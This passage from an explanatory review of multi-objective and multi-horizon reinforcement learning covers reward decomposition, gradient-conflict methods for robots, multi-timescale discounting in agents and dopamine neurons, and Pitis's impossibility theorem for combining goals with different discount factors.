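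They tested this in Pac-Boy, a simplified game with 75 possible fruit positions, two randomly moving ghosts, 1 point per fruit and a 10-point penalty for touching a ghost. With γ = 0.9, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. With γ = 0.4, it played almost perfectly, since heading for the nearest fruit is a good strategy in that maze. But when they added random noise to the rewards, the short-sighted agent could no longer detect distant fruit.

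In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues found similar failures in two other tasks. In a grid world with gold, treasure, a monster and cliffs, the agent stopped directly below the treasure and pushed against a wall until time ran out. Taking the treasure would have ended the run. The treasure head estimated future reward as if the agent would still take the treasure later, and the gold head estimated it as if the agent would first go back for the gold. In a simulated moon landing, the agent learned to crash, apparently because ending the run quickly avoided the penalties for fuel and speed.

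The random-walk values in the Ms. Pac-Man agent do not have this flaw, because every head estimates value under the same random policy. The values therefore add up to exactly the value of random play under the full reward. But a random walker near a ghost often runs into it, so these values make an agent too cautious. In Pac-Boy, the agent that used them rarely ate all the fruit.

### Evaluating every component under one policy

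Russell and Zimdars proposed a fix for this problem before the Hybrid Reward Architecture existed, in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). Their agent is built from subagents, each with its own reward and learning process. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' Q-values and picks the action with the highest total, as in the later method. But the subagents learn with Sarsa, which bases its target on the action the agent actually takes next. Russell and Zimdars showed that this leads to the best overall policy, whereas separate Q-learning does not. The Maluuba team knew of this work and deliberately gave up the guarantee to get values that are easier to learn.

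Sarsa has a drawback of its own. Agents usually make some random moves during training in order to explore, and Sarsa's values include the cost of those moves. Juozapaitis and colleagues use a variant of Q-learning that avoids this by asking which next action has the highest total across all the components. The three targets for component k differ only in the next action:

| Method | Target for Qₖ(s, a) | Next action |
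|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Reward Architecture, basic version | rₖ + γQₖ(s′, aₖ) | aₖ is the best action for component k alone |
| Q-decomposition with Sarsa | rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a′) | a′ is the action the agent takes next |
| Decomposed Q-learning | rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a\*) | a\* is the action with the highest sum over all components |

To see what decomposed Q-learning achieves, add its targets over all the components. The rewards rₖ add up to the ordinary reward r, and the values Qₖ(s′, a\*) add up to the total value Q(s′, a\*). Since a\* is the action with the highest total, the sum is

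r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

This is the target of ordinary Q-learning on the undivided reward, so the total converges to the ordinary value function and the agent learns the same policy as it would without decomposition. At the junction, the three heads' values for entering the first corridor are now 1, γ² and γ⁴, because all three are calculated for the same route. They add up to 2.47, compared with 2.22 for waiting, so the agent moves.

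Splitting a reward in this way can change how fast an agent learns and how much of its reasons people can see, but it does not change the goal. It does not help someone who wants a policy like B in the robot example, which no weighted sum selects.

The argument holds only if every component has the same discount factor and each head has enough information to work out a\*. The second condition is awkward because the method's main attraction was that a head could ignore most of the game. A head that observes only one pellet lacks the information to predict where the other pellets and the ghosts will lead the agent. Laroche and colleagues prove that their version of the repair finds the best policy when every head observes the full state, but they offer no such guarantee otherwise. In Pac-Boy, it still learned a nearly optimal policy with γ = 0.9, even though each head observed only the player's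 position and one fruit. It also coped with noise far better than the short-sighted agent did. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small maze.

Another reason to split rewards, which does not depend on small inputs, is that they can differ so much in size that one network struggles to learn them together. In Ms. Pac-Man, they range from 10 for a pellet to 5,000 for a banana. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi and Tavakoli, 2022) proves that the repaired method still converges when each component learns its values on a different scale, such as a logarithmic one, as long as all components use the jointly best next action.

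DeepMind's Agent57, the first program to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games, uses a split of this kind. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, gave the agent one network for the game's score and another for a curiosity reward, which it earns for reaching unfamiliar situations. Both networks learn under the same policy, the one that maximises their weighted total. The paper shows that this is equivalent in theory to learning a single value for the combined reward. In practice the split made training more stable, because each network could adapt to the size and noise of its own reward. (Agent57 had other improvements too, including a controller that chose how much to explore, so its record does not measure the benefit of the split alone.)

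Reward decomposition makes an agent's choices more transparent by letting us compare two actions component by component. If firing a lander's main engine scores higher than doing nothing, subtracting one list of values from the other shows which components made the difference. When there are many components, Juozapaitis and colleagues show only the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. For instance, if an action gains 6 on speed and 3 on position but loses 4 on fuel, the explanation needs to include only speed, because its gain is larger than the loss on fuel.

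In the moon landing, the repaired agent landed safely and consistently, but the component values, unlike the score, showed that its choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards and hardly at all on the penalty for crashing. Shaping rewards are extra rewards that designers add to guide learning, in this case for slowing down and approaching the pad. The component values also exposed an error in training, since some heads that could only receive penalties were predicting large positive values.

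These explanations are only as accurate as the component values they use. In the grid world, the basic version's values were far from the returns its policy produced, while the repaired methods' values were almost exact. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that, with the repair and with tables instead of neural networks, each component's value converges to the return that component receives under the best overall policy. Fatemi and Tavakoli warn that even with the repair, a component's value has no meaning by itself, such as an expected return. Given the proof, this seems too strong, though the values may well be hard to interpret while the policy is still changing.

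### Conflicting gradients in robots

Robots often have more reward terms than games do. A designer may reward a walking robot for matching a target speed and penalise it for high torque, jerky movement and bending its joints too far. Designers usually train the robot on the total reward with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly in small steps. PPO trains an actor network to choose actions and a critic network to estimate the value of each state. If an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, PPO makes the actor more likely to choose it.

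In *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025) give the critic one output per reward term. Every output estimates the value of the policy the robot is following, so their method, GCR-PPO, does not create attractors. They can then calculate a gradient for each term, which is the direction to change the actor's parameters to improve that term fastest.

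Two gradients conflict when they are more than 90 degrees apart, or equivalently when their dot product is negative. A small step along one of them then makes the other term worse. Ordinary PPO adds the gradients together without showing that they conflict. GCR-PPO compares them in pairs and, where two of them conflict, removes the part of one that opposes the other:

gᵢ ← gᵢ − (gᵢ · gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖²) gⱼ

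The designer first sorts the terms into task terms, such as speed, and regularisers, such as the torque penalty, which keep the movement realistic. If a task term and a regulariser conflict, the method changes only the regulariser's gradient. If two terms in the same group conflict, it treats them alike.

Suppose the actor has two parameters, the task gradient is (2, 0) and the regulariser's gradient is (−1, 1). Their dot product is −2, so they conflict. Ordinary PPO would step along their sum, (1, 1). GCR-PPO first changes the regulariser's gradient to (0, 1) and then steps along (2, 1). The task improves twice as fast, but the regulariser, which would have stayed the same under ordinary PPO, gets slightly worse, because (2, 1) · (−1, 1) = −1.

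Unlike the repair to Q-learning, GCR-PPO can change the agent's goal as well as how it learns. At a policy that maximises the sum of one task term and one regulariser, the two terms' gradients are equal and opposite, so ordinary PPO stops. GCR-PPO would remove the regulariser's gradient there and keep improving performance on the task. Munn and colleagues describe the regularisers as soft constraints and state that the method does not guarantee Pareto-optimal results.

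GCR-PPO had a higher average return than PPO on ten of 13 simulated robot tasks, with ten runs of each. The improvement was statistically significant on four tasks. On one, a four-legged robot crossing rough ground, GCR-PPO did slightly worse, and that difference was also statistically significant. The average gain across all 13 tasks was 4.6%, measured as the difference between the two scores divided by their mean. Most of it came from two tasks. The score rose from 277 to 330 for a running humanoid, and from 23 to 33 for a two-legged robot that walks while using its arms. The other eleven tasks gained only about 0.6% on average.

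That pattern fits the theory reasonably well, since tasks with more conflict tended to gain more (a rank correlation of 0.74). The quadcopter task had almost no conflicting pairs of terms, and performance on it hardly changed. The two-legged robot averaged about 31 conflicting pairs and gained the most.

Munn and colleagues suspected that years of tuning had made the standard tasks unusually favourable to PPO, so they built two new ones. In one, a humanoid had to run while meeting up to four extra goals, such as a certain stride length, hip height or energy use. PPO typically learned to run but neglected the extra goals, whereas GCR-PPO found, for example, a fast gait with long strides and low hips. GCR-PPO outperformed PPO on every combination of goals they tried, by 80% on average. In the other task, a humanoid had to throw a ball while meeting up to six extra goals, and the gain was only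 2.6%. The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 9.5% over all 15 tasks, but the average would be about 4.5% without the running task.

In tests of partial versions of the method, neither keeping the rewards apart nor resolving conflicts even-handedly was enough to help reliably. Giving the critic separate outputs without resolving any conflicts gained 2.1% on the standard tasks but lost 12% on the new ones. Resolving conflicts without giving the task priority did as well as the full method on the standard tasks, but lost 17% on average on the new ones, including a 65% drop in throwing. On the harder tasks, the agent also needed a person to say which reward terms mattered more.

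The extra work lengthened training by up to 54%, or about 47 minutes, and resolving conflicts took almost all of that time. The number of pairs to check grows with the square of the number of reward terms, so the added time may matter more for robots with many more goals. Results also varied more from run to run than with PPO.

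## One reward valued over several time horizons, in machines and brains

An agent with only one reward can still face a conflict, because the action that brings the most reward soon may not bring the most in the long run. Designers normally settle this in advance by choosing the discount factor γ. Rewards much more than 1/(1 − γ) steps away count for little, so this number is the agent's effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. For a game where the total score matters, designers would ideally not discount at all, but values that include distant rewards are hard to learn, so they usually compromise on a single γ a little below 1. An agent can instead learn values for several horizons at once. This splits the value by distance in time, whereas the Ms. Pac-Man agent split it by the source of the points.

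### Learning the near future first

One such method is TD(Δ), which Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Separating value functions across time-scales*. TD stands for temporal-difference learning, the family of methods that includes Q-learning and Sarsa, and Δ stands for a difference between two value functions.

The designer first chooses a rising series of discount factors, γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on. Let Vᵢ be the value function for γᵢ. The agent learns V₀, which has the shortest horizon, in the ordinary way. For each longer horizon, it learns only how much the value grows:

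Wᵢ(s) = Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ₋₁(s)

Adding V₀ and all the differences gives the value for the longest horizon. To find an update for Wᵢ, start from the Bellman equations for the two value functions:

Vᵢ(s) = E[r + γᵢVᵢ(s′)]

Vᵢ₋₁(s) = E[r + γᵢ₋₁Vᵢ₋₁(s′)]

Subtracting the second from the first cancels the reward r. Since Vᵢ(s′) equals Vᵢ₋₁(s′) + Wᵢ(s′), the result is

Wᵢ(s) = E[(γᵢ − γᵢ₋₁)Vᵢ₋₁(s′) + γᵢWᵢ(s′)]

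This is another Bellman equation, with a fraction of the shorter-horizon value in place of the reward, so the agent can learn Wᵢ with the usual algorithms.

Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its value is 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 the value is 10, with γ = 0.99 it is 100, and the difference is 90. This difference satisfies the equation, since 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90.

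Short horizons are easier to learn for two reasons. Each update bases the new estimate partly on the old one, which multiplies any error in the old one by γ. Without randomness, ten rounds of updates reduce an error to about 0.1% of its original size when γ = 0.5, but only to 90% when γ = 0.99. Short-horizon returns also vary less from run to run, because fewer chance events affect them. Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker (2019), whose *Composite Q-learning* builds on the same idea, point out that the easy predictions can settle early and give the harder ones a steadier base.

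Splitting the value does not by itself speed up learning. Romoff and colleagues prove that, for tables and other linear value functions, TD(Δ) produces the same total as the ordinary method if every component uses the same learning rate and equivalent settings. The benefit comes from choosing these separately for each component, including the number of real rewards the agent adds up before relying on its estimate of the rest. A larger number makes the target less dependent on an estimate that may be wrong, but more subject to chance. Romoff and colleagues suggest using about 1/(1 − γ) rewards for each component, which is 2 for γ = 0.5 and 100 for γ = 0.99. The drawback of splitting is that errors in the short-horizon values carry over into all the longer ones.

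In a small test with five states arranged in a ring, this setting made the value estimates as accurate as those of the ordinary method or more so at all seven horizons tried, from 4 to 250 steps. Romoff and colleagues then added TD(Δ) to PPO, the policy-learning algorithm that the walking robots used, and trained it on nine hard Atari games. The longest horizon was 100 steps, and each shorter one was half the length of the next. The scores are averages over ten runs:

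| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO with TD(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 29,074 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,273 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,428 |
| Alien | 11.3 | 1,315 | 1,606 |
| Bank Heist | 6.3 | 1,190 | 1,183 |
| Frostbite | 5.0 | 294 | 292 |
| Amidar | 4.6 | 575 | 731 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 396 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,118 |

TD(Δ) mostly helped where rewards were frequent and did badly where they were rare. In Zaxxon, a value function that looks only a few steps ahead is probably close to zero most of the time, so the estimates for longer horizons have little to build on. When Romoff and colleagues used two components and lengthened the shorter horizon, the method roughly matched PPO on the two games where it had scored lower. A designer may therefore have to tune several discount factors instead of one. The gains do not seem to come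 from the larger network, because a version of PPO with the same number of outputs, trained only on their sum, scored lower than TD(Δ) on all five games where TD(Δ) beat PPO.

Kalweit and colleagues split the value at a fixed number of steps instead. One part predicts the rewards of the next n steps, and the other predicts the rewards after that. This method is also equivalent to ordinary Q-learning when all the learning rates are equal. With separate rates, it needed less data than a version of TD(Δ) on several simulated robot tasks.

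Neither method changes what the agent is trying to achieve, because the parts add up to the ordinary value.

### From exponential to hyperbolic discounting

An agent's preferences change if it averages the values for different discount factors instead of adding up differences. Ordinary discounting is exponential, so a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value. People, monkeys, rats and pigeons often behave as if the fraction were 1/(1 + kt), where k sets how steeply value falls. This is called hyperbolic discounting, and under it value falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly.

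Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*. A stranger offers you $1 million now or $1.1 million tomorrow, and many people would take the money now. If the stranger instead offers $1 million in 365 days or $1.1 million in 366 days, many would choose the larger sum. Hyperbolic discounting with k = 1 per day gives the same pattern:

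| Choice | Value of $1 million | Value of $1.1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Now or tomorrow | $1,000,000 | $1,100,000 / 2 = $550,000 |
| In 365 or 366 days | $1,000,000 / 366 = $2,732 | $1,100,000 / 367 = $2,997 |

With these numbers, the preference switches when the smaller sum is nine days away. The k here is unrealistically large, but a smaller k also gives a reversal if the percentage difference between the sums is smaller. An exponential discounter never switches, because the larger sum is worth 1.1γ times as much as the smaller one at any delay.

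A hyperbolic discount is an average of exponential ones. If γ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average of γᵗ is

∫₀¹ γᵗ dγ = 1/(1 + t)

An average of exponential discount curves falls more slowly as the delay grows, because it depends more and more on the curves with high discount factors. After one step, a reward keeps 10% of its value at γ = 0.1 and 90% at γ = 0.9. After ten steps, it keeps almost none of its value at γ = 0.1 and 35% at γ = 0.9. Because a return is a sum of rewards, the same averaging works for value functions. An agent can learn Q-values for many discount factors under one policy and average them to get that policy's hyperbolic Q-values.

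Fedus and colleagues also use a 1998 result by Sozou to explain why such a discount might be sensible. If an animal has a known chance of 1 − γ of dying at each step, its chance of surviving to collect a reward t steps away is γᵗ, so it should discount exponentially. If it does not know how dangerous its surroundings are, it should average over the possible levels of risk, and the resulting discount can be hyperbolic. Similarly, a stranger who has not broken a promise for 365 days is unlikely to break it the next day. This explains why someone might make both choices today, but not why the same person would change their mind as the date approaches, because a year without a broken promise should have made them more willing to wait.

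### Many small agents with one vote

Hyperbolic discounting is difficult to build directly into a learning algorithm because the Bellman equation applies the same discount at every step. An algorithm that multiplied by 1/(1 + 1) at each step would discount exponentially, with γ = 0.5. It would value a reward of 1 ten steps away at (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.001, instead of the hyperbolic value of 1/11, or about 0.09.

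*Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations* (Kurth-Nelson and Redish, 2009) avoids this by modelling an animal as a collection of small agents, each with its own discount factor and value function. The agents vote on each action according to the value they expect from it. Although each agent discounts exponentially, the animal as a whole discounts hyperbolically.

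Kurth-Nelson and Redish simulated a standard animal experiment in which the subject chooses between a small reward after a short delay and a large one after a longer delay. The experimenter looks for the longer delay at which the subject picks both options equally often. If the large reward is twice the small one, an exponential discounter is indifferent when the delays differ by a fixed amount. For a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1, the longer delay must be 1 more than twice the shorter one, so the gap widens as both rewards move further away. The gap widened for the simulated animal, as it does for real animals.

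Hyperbolic discounting over several steps depended on the separate value functions. When Kurth-Nelson and Redish gave the small agents different discount factors but a shared value function, the model still discounted hyperbolically over a single long step. But over a chain of ten short steps it discounted exponentially, because the sharing averaged the discount factors again at every step.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish also changed the mix of small agents, and a larger share of fast-discounting agents made the whole model discount faster. A different mix might explain why smokers, problem gamblers and drug users discount faster than other people. But a single hyperbolic discount with a larger k would predict much the same behaviour, and they think it would take very large data sets to tell the two explanations apart.

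Fedus and colleagues tested whether hyperbolic discounting helps artificial agents. In their first task, the agent chose one of several paths, where path number i was i² steps long and led to a reward of i. The risk of dying at each step was constant within a run but varied between runs, and the agent could not observe it. The hyperbolic agent's estimates of the paths' values were almost exact, with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 or more for five agents with a single discount factor γ. But an agent with a well-chosen γ of 0.975 also picked the right path. When the risks came from a different distribution than the hyperbolic agent assumed, its error was 0.235, only slightly lower than the 0.266 of the agent with a γ of 0.975.

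The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong agent of the time, in 14 of 19 Atari games. Fedus and colleagues then trained another agent that learned values for the same horizons but used only one of them to choose its actions, and it did almost as well. The improvement therefore came from learning about many horizons rather than from choosing actions hyperbolically, probably because the extra predictions helped the shared network learn useful features of the game. The experiments used only three runs per game, and the extra predictions hurt performance in some games when combined with one of Rainbow's other components.

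### Dopamine signals in rats and mice

Brains may also learn over several horizons. Many neuroscientists think that brief changes in dopamine, a chemical messenger, signal the error in an animal's prediction of reward:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Temporal-difference learning uses this same error to correct its values. Researchers dispute how well the theory describes dopamine's role in behaviour, although *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) reports that one brain circuit responds much as the γV(s′) − V(s) part of the error requires. If the theory is right, a surprising cue that promises a reward of size R in t seconds should cause an error of about γᵗR. Experimenters can therefore estimate γ from how much the dopamine response shrinks as the promised delay grows.

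In *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024) used a fluorescent sensor to record dopamine in three parts of the rat striatum, a region involved in choosing actions. The dorsolateral part helps to control brief movements, the ventral part helps with motivation over longer periods, and the dorsomedial part lies between them. Five rats learned that three tones signalled a possible sugar pellet after 0.6, 3 and 12 seconds respectively. The tone for 0.6 seconds produced almost as large a response as an unexpected pellet in the ventral striatum, but a much smaller response in the dorsolateral striatum. Discounting of delayed rewards was fastest in the dorsolateral part and slowest in the ventral part, whether the researchers fitted exponential or hyperbolic curves.

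The regions also differed in how far back they tracked rewards. In another task, 12 rats poked their noses into holes that gave rewards with a probability that changed without warning. Dopamine responses to a reward were smaller when recent rewards had been plentiful, as the theory predicts. The period over which past rewards had this effect was shortest in the dorsolateral striatum and longest in the ventral striatum.

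A third experiment gives some support to the idea that learning is slower over long horizons. Thirteen rats heard tones that were followed by a pellet 75%, 25% or 0% of the time. Ventral dopamine was slow to distinguish the tones, and after 15 days it still rose slightly for the one that never led to a pellet. Mohebi and colleagues reproduced this with a neural network whose three parts had time horizons of 2, 10 and 1,000 seconds. In this task, 1,000 seconds would contain roughly 40 trials and 20 pellets, so hearing the best tone instead of the worst changes the expected total by only about 4%. The part with the 10-second horizon learned the difference much sooner.

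Recordings from monkeys also suggest that different neurons value reward over different time horizons. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals*, by Enomoto, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020), describes two example neurons. The deeper one, closer to the middle of the brain, had a fitted discount factor of 0.66, while the one nearer the side had a factor of 0, meaning it responded only to immediate reward.

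The clearest evidence about individual neurons comes from Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*. Eight mice learned that four smells were followed by water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. The researchers estimated a discount factor for each of 50 dopamine neurons. The average was 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21. For water 3.75 seconds away, a neuron one standard deviation above the average would respond at about 38% of full strength, and a neuron one standard deviation below it at about 2%.

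Exponential curves fitted the individual neurons better than hyperbolic ones, as the model of many small agents predicts. An earlier study found the opposite, but Masset and colleagues argue that it was biased because it used unexpected rewards as the zero-delay case, and surprise alone can enlarge the response.

A range of discount factors also preserves information that a single discount factor loses. Suppose one cue signals a reward of 1 in one second and another signals a reward of 2 in two seconds. A neuron with γ = 0.5 values both cues at 0.5. A neuron with γ = 0.9 values them at 0.9 and 1.62, so the two neurons together can distinguish the cues. Masset and colleagues could estimate when the water would arrive from the pattern across all the recorded neurons. Their estimates were more accurate than those of a model with one discount factor for the three longer delays, but not for the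 shortest.

They found a similar spread in a second task, where 13 mice watched a virtual corridor move past and received water at the end. Average dopamine activity rose as the reward approached, but some of the 90 neurons became less active and others became more active and then less. Different discount factors can explain this. If the value of the mouse's position grows from 1 to 1.25 in one step, a neuron with γ = 0.9 has an error of 0.9 × 1.25 − 1, or about +0.13, while a neuron with γ = 0.7 has an error of about −0.13. Among 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, those with a high discount factor in one tended to have a high one in the other (a rank correlation of 0.45). The discount factor may therefore depend partly on the neuron itself, not just on the task.

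None of this shows that the brain tracks different goals separately. Each experiment offered only one kind of reward, either sugar or water, and no second goal competed with it. An animal that combined hunger, thirst and danger into one number could still value that number over several horizons.

The recordings also do not show how the brain combines the horizons. Mohebi and colleagues state that they do not address this. Masset and colleagues used the mice's licking in anticipation of water to measure the animals' own discounting, and found no correlation between it and the neurons' discount factors. In the corridor task, a model in which all the neurons shared one value function gave similar results to one in which each had its own. Whether the neurons share a value function matters for the claim that a mix of neurons explains hyperbolic choices, because in Kurth-Nelson and Redish's simulations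 only separate value functions produced hyperbolic discounting over a chain of steps.

### Letting the agent adjust its horizon

An average with fixed weights balances near and far rewards the same way everywhere, but the best balance can depend on where the agent is. A 2023 preprint by Masset and colleagues includes a simulated maze with two junctions, one far from a dependable reward and one close to another. Most other places gave small random rewards. After limited experience, long-horizon values were more accurate at the first junction, while short-horizon values were better at the second because they gave less weight to the random rewards further on. A network given values for one discount factor chose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 94% for a network given values for two discount factors.

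In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) let the agent learn how to balance the time horizons in each state. They first show that the effect of the discount factor γ can be hard to predict. In one example, turning left earns 10 at once, while turning right earns 0, then 50, then −50. The right turn has a value of 50γ − 50γ², which is 4.5 for γ = 0.1, 12.5 for γ = 0.5 and 4.5 for γ = 0.9. Only an agent with an intermediate γ turns right, although the left turn earns more in total.

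Their method learns a separate table of Q-values for each of several discount factors between 0.5 and 1. A small network called a gate takes in the current state and gives each table a weight wᵢ(s). The weights are positive and add up to 1. The agent then chooses actions by the combined value:

Q(s, a) = w₁(s)Q₁(s, a) + w₂(s)Q₂(s, a) + …

The gate adjusts its weights to reduce the prediction error of this combined value, calculated without discounting. In effect, the total undiscounted reward is the goal, and the shorter horizons are aids to learning. This error may not always identify the best horizon. Far from any reward, a table with a short horizon predicts values near zero for both the current step and the next, so its error is small even though it gives the agent no guidance.

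Samiei and colleagues trained the agent on three grid tasks in succession, each for 4,000 runs, and repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. Agents with a single discount factor had done best at different horizons in each task:

| Task | Rewards | Best horizons for a single discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 40 items worth 1 each | 16 to 32 steps |
| Reaching a goal | 40 for the goal, −0.1 for touching lava | 32 to 512 steps |
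| Four rooms | 36 for a jackpot that disappears, 0.5 for each of eight small items | 128 steps |

The adaptive agent scored between 36 and 40 in all three tasks, about as well as the best single discount factor for each. In the first two tasks, the gate mostly favoured horizons that also worked well alone. In the third, it favoured horizons that worked poorly alone for five of the seeds. The agent still learned to reach the jackpot every time, even where an ordinary agent with the favoured discount factor failed. It was less reliable at collecting the small items.

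These results suggest that an agent can adjust its horizon without a person choosing γ, although the researchers still reset its exploration and gave it a learning rate picked for the new task at every change of task. They did not compare the method with other ways of adapting the discount factor, and it has so far worked only with tables, in small grids. Samiei and colleagues suggest that the same gate could weigh value functions with different learning objectives, which would let an agent shift between goals as well as horizons, but they have not tested this.

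## Goals with different discount factors: the work-and-play agent

An agent with several goals may need a different time horizon for each. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, give the example of manufacturing, where some costs fall as workers gain experience and others fall as components become cheaper, each at its own rate. *Towards Pareto-Optimal Tool-Integrated Agents with Pareto Ranking Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on training agents to use software tools, also gives each goal its own discount factor in its formal model. That model keeps the returns separate in a vector, and the difficulty arises when they are added together.

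Silviu Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates the difficulty with an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play earns 0.5 on the play goal, which has a discount factor γ of 0.5. A day of work earns 0.3 on the work goal, which has a γ of 0.9. The choice on one day does not affect the options on the next, and the two goals have equal weight, so the value of a plan is the sum of its two returns. Playing for ever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1, and working for ever is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. Two mixed plans do better:

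| Plan | Return on play | Return on work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

Viewed from day one, the best plan is to play on the first day and work on every later day. Play is worth 0.5 on day one and work is worth 0.3. On day two, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and work is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. After that, play loses half its value each day and work loses only a tenth, so work remains worth more.

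Now suppose the agent makes a new plan every morning with the same equal weights. On day two it faces the same choice as on day one, so the best plan is again to play once and then work. The same thing happens every day after that, so the agent keeps playing, always planning to start work tomorrow, and never does. Its total is 1.00, the lowest of the four. The reversal has the same source as in hyperbolic discounting, since the agent mixes two exponential discounts afresh each day. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* discusses the wider problem of people whose separate decisions together serve their lasting concerns badly.

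Foresight alone does not help. Even if the agent knows it will play tomorrow, its own preferences still favour playing today, because 0.5 is more than 0.3 whatever happens later. It needs either a way to commit on day one to what it will do on day two, or a reason to choose differently when day two comes.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding goals up

One could blame the adding. After all, a weighted sum also fails to select a policy like B in the robot example. Pitis defends it by starting from conditions that a rational agent with several goals should arguably meet:

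- Expected-utility rationality: preferences over gambles meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, both for each goal and for the agent as a whole.
- Dynamic consistency: if one future is better than another when the agent looks ahead past a given step, it is still better once the agent has taken that step.
- Pareto indifference: if two prospects are equally good on every goal, they are equally good overall.

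There are also some technical conditions. The first and third conditions are enough to guarantee a weighted sum. This follows from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 about how the good of a group depends on the good of its members. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives an informal proof that uses fruit.

Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so let a banana score 1 and a coconut 0 for each of them. Ann is indifferent between an apple and a 60% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), so an apple scores 0.6 for her. By the same method, a strawberry scores 0.8 for Bob. For the pair, two bananas score 1 and two coconuts score 0. Suppose a banana for one and a coconut for the other scores 0.5, whoever gets the banana. What should an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Bob score?

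If x is the value of both people getting the fruit they like, a coin toss between that outcome and coconuts for both is worth 0.5x. In a second lottery, the coin decides which person gets the fruit they like, and the other gets a coconut. Each person has the same 50% chance of getting the fruit they like in both lotteries, so Pareto indifference makes the lotteries equally good. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is as good as a 60% chance of the outcome that scores 0.5, so it scores 0.3. A strawberry for Bob with a coconut for Ann scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The second lottery is worth the average of these scores, 0.35, so x must be 0.7, which equals 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8.

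The argument shows only that the scores combine as a weighted sum. It does not determine the weights, since the two values of 0.5 were an assumption.

Pitis applies the theorem to goals instead of people. Others apply it to AI systems that serve many people at once. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) sets out that argument, then criticises the whole approach of adding up preferences on practical, political and philosophical grounds.

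Someone could reasonably want B in the robot example. Harsanyi's theorem does not prove that this is a mistake, but anyone who wants B has to reject one of the theorem's conditions. Pareto indifference requires the coin toss between A and C to be as good as an imaginary policy that scores (5, 5) on every run. Someone who applies maximin to each run rejects this, while someone who applies it to the averages accepts it but violates independence, because mixing A with the equally bad C raises the score. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who have rejected each condition.

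### Why no single discount factor works

The first and third conditions give the weighted sum, and adding dynamic consistency causes the conflict. Take any step, and let P and W be the returns on play and work from everything after it. Before the step, the agent values that future at

0.5P + 0.9W

After the step, an agent with unchanged weights values the same future at P + W. If the combined reward is Markovian, the Bellman equation must hold with some combined discount factor γ, so that

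0.5P + 0.9W = γ(P + W)

for every possible future. A future that contains only play requires γ = 0.5. One that contains only work requires γ = 0.9. No number is both.

The disagreement also affects choices. A change of plan that would add 1.5 to P and take 1 from W looks bad before the step, when it gains 0.75 and loses 0.9, but good after the step, when it gains 1.5 and loses 1.

This is the idea behind Pitis's impossibility theorem. The combined discount factor would have to equal that of every goal with any weight, which is possible only if all the goals share one discount factor or a single goal gets all the weight. Otherwise, no Markovian reward can combine the goals and meet all the conditions. The work-and-play agent also breaks the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues, because each step shrinks differences in play by half and differences in work by a tenth.

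Economists had already found much the same conflict among people who differ in patience. In *The aggregation of preferences* (2011), Zuber showed that if a group's preferences match its members' whenever they all agree, the group's preferences can be independent of the past and stay consistent only under strict conditions. Jackson and Yariv concluded in *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) that a group whose members differ at all in time preference must accept inconsistency, inefficiency or a dictator.

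The theorem rules out a reward that ignores the past. The claim that a scalar reward suffices still partly holds, because the sum of the two returns is one number.

### Letting the weights change

Pitis's repair is short. After each step, multiply each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor:

wᵢ ← γᵢwᵢ

On day two, the weight on play is 0.5 and the weight on work is 0.9. Working from now on is worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the play plus 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.43 for the work, or 2.68 in total. Working now is worth slightly more, so the agent starts work, as it had planned.

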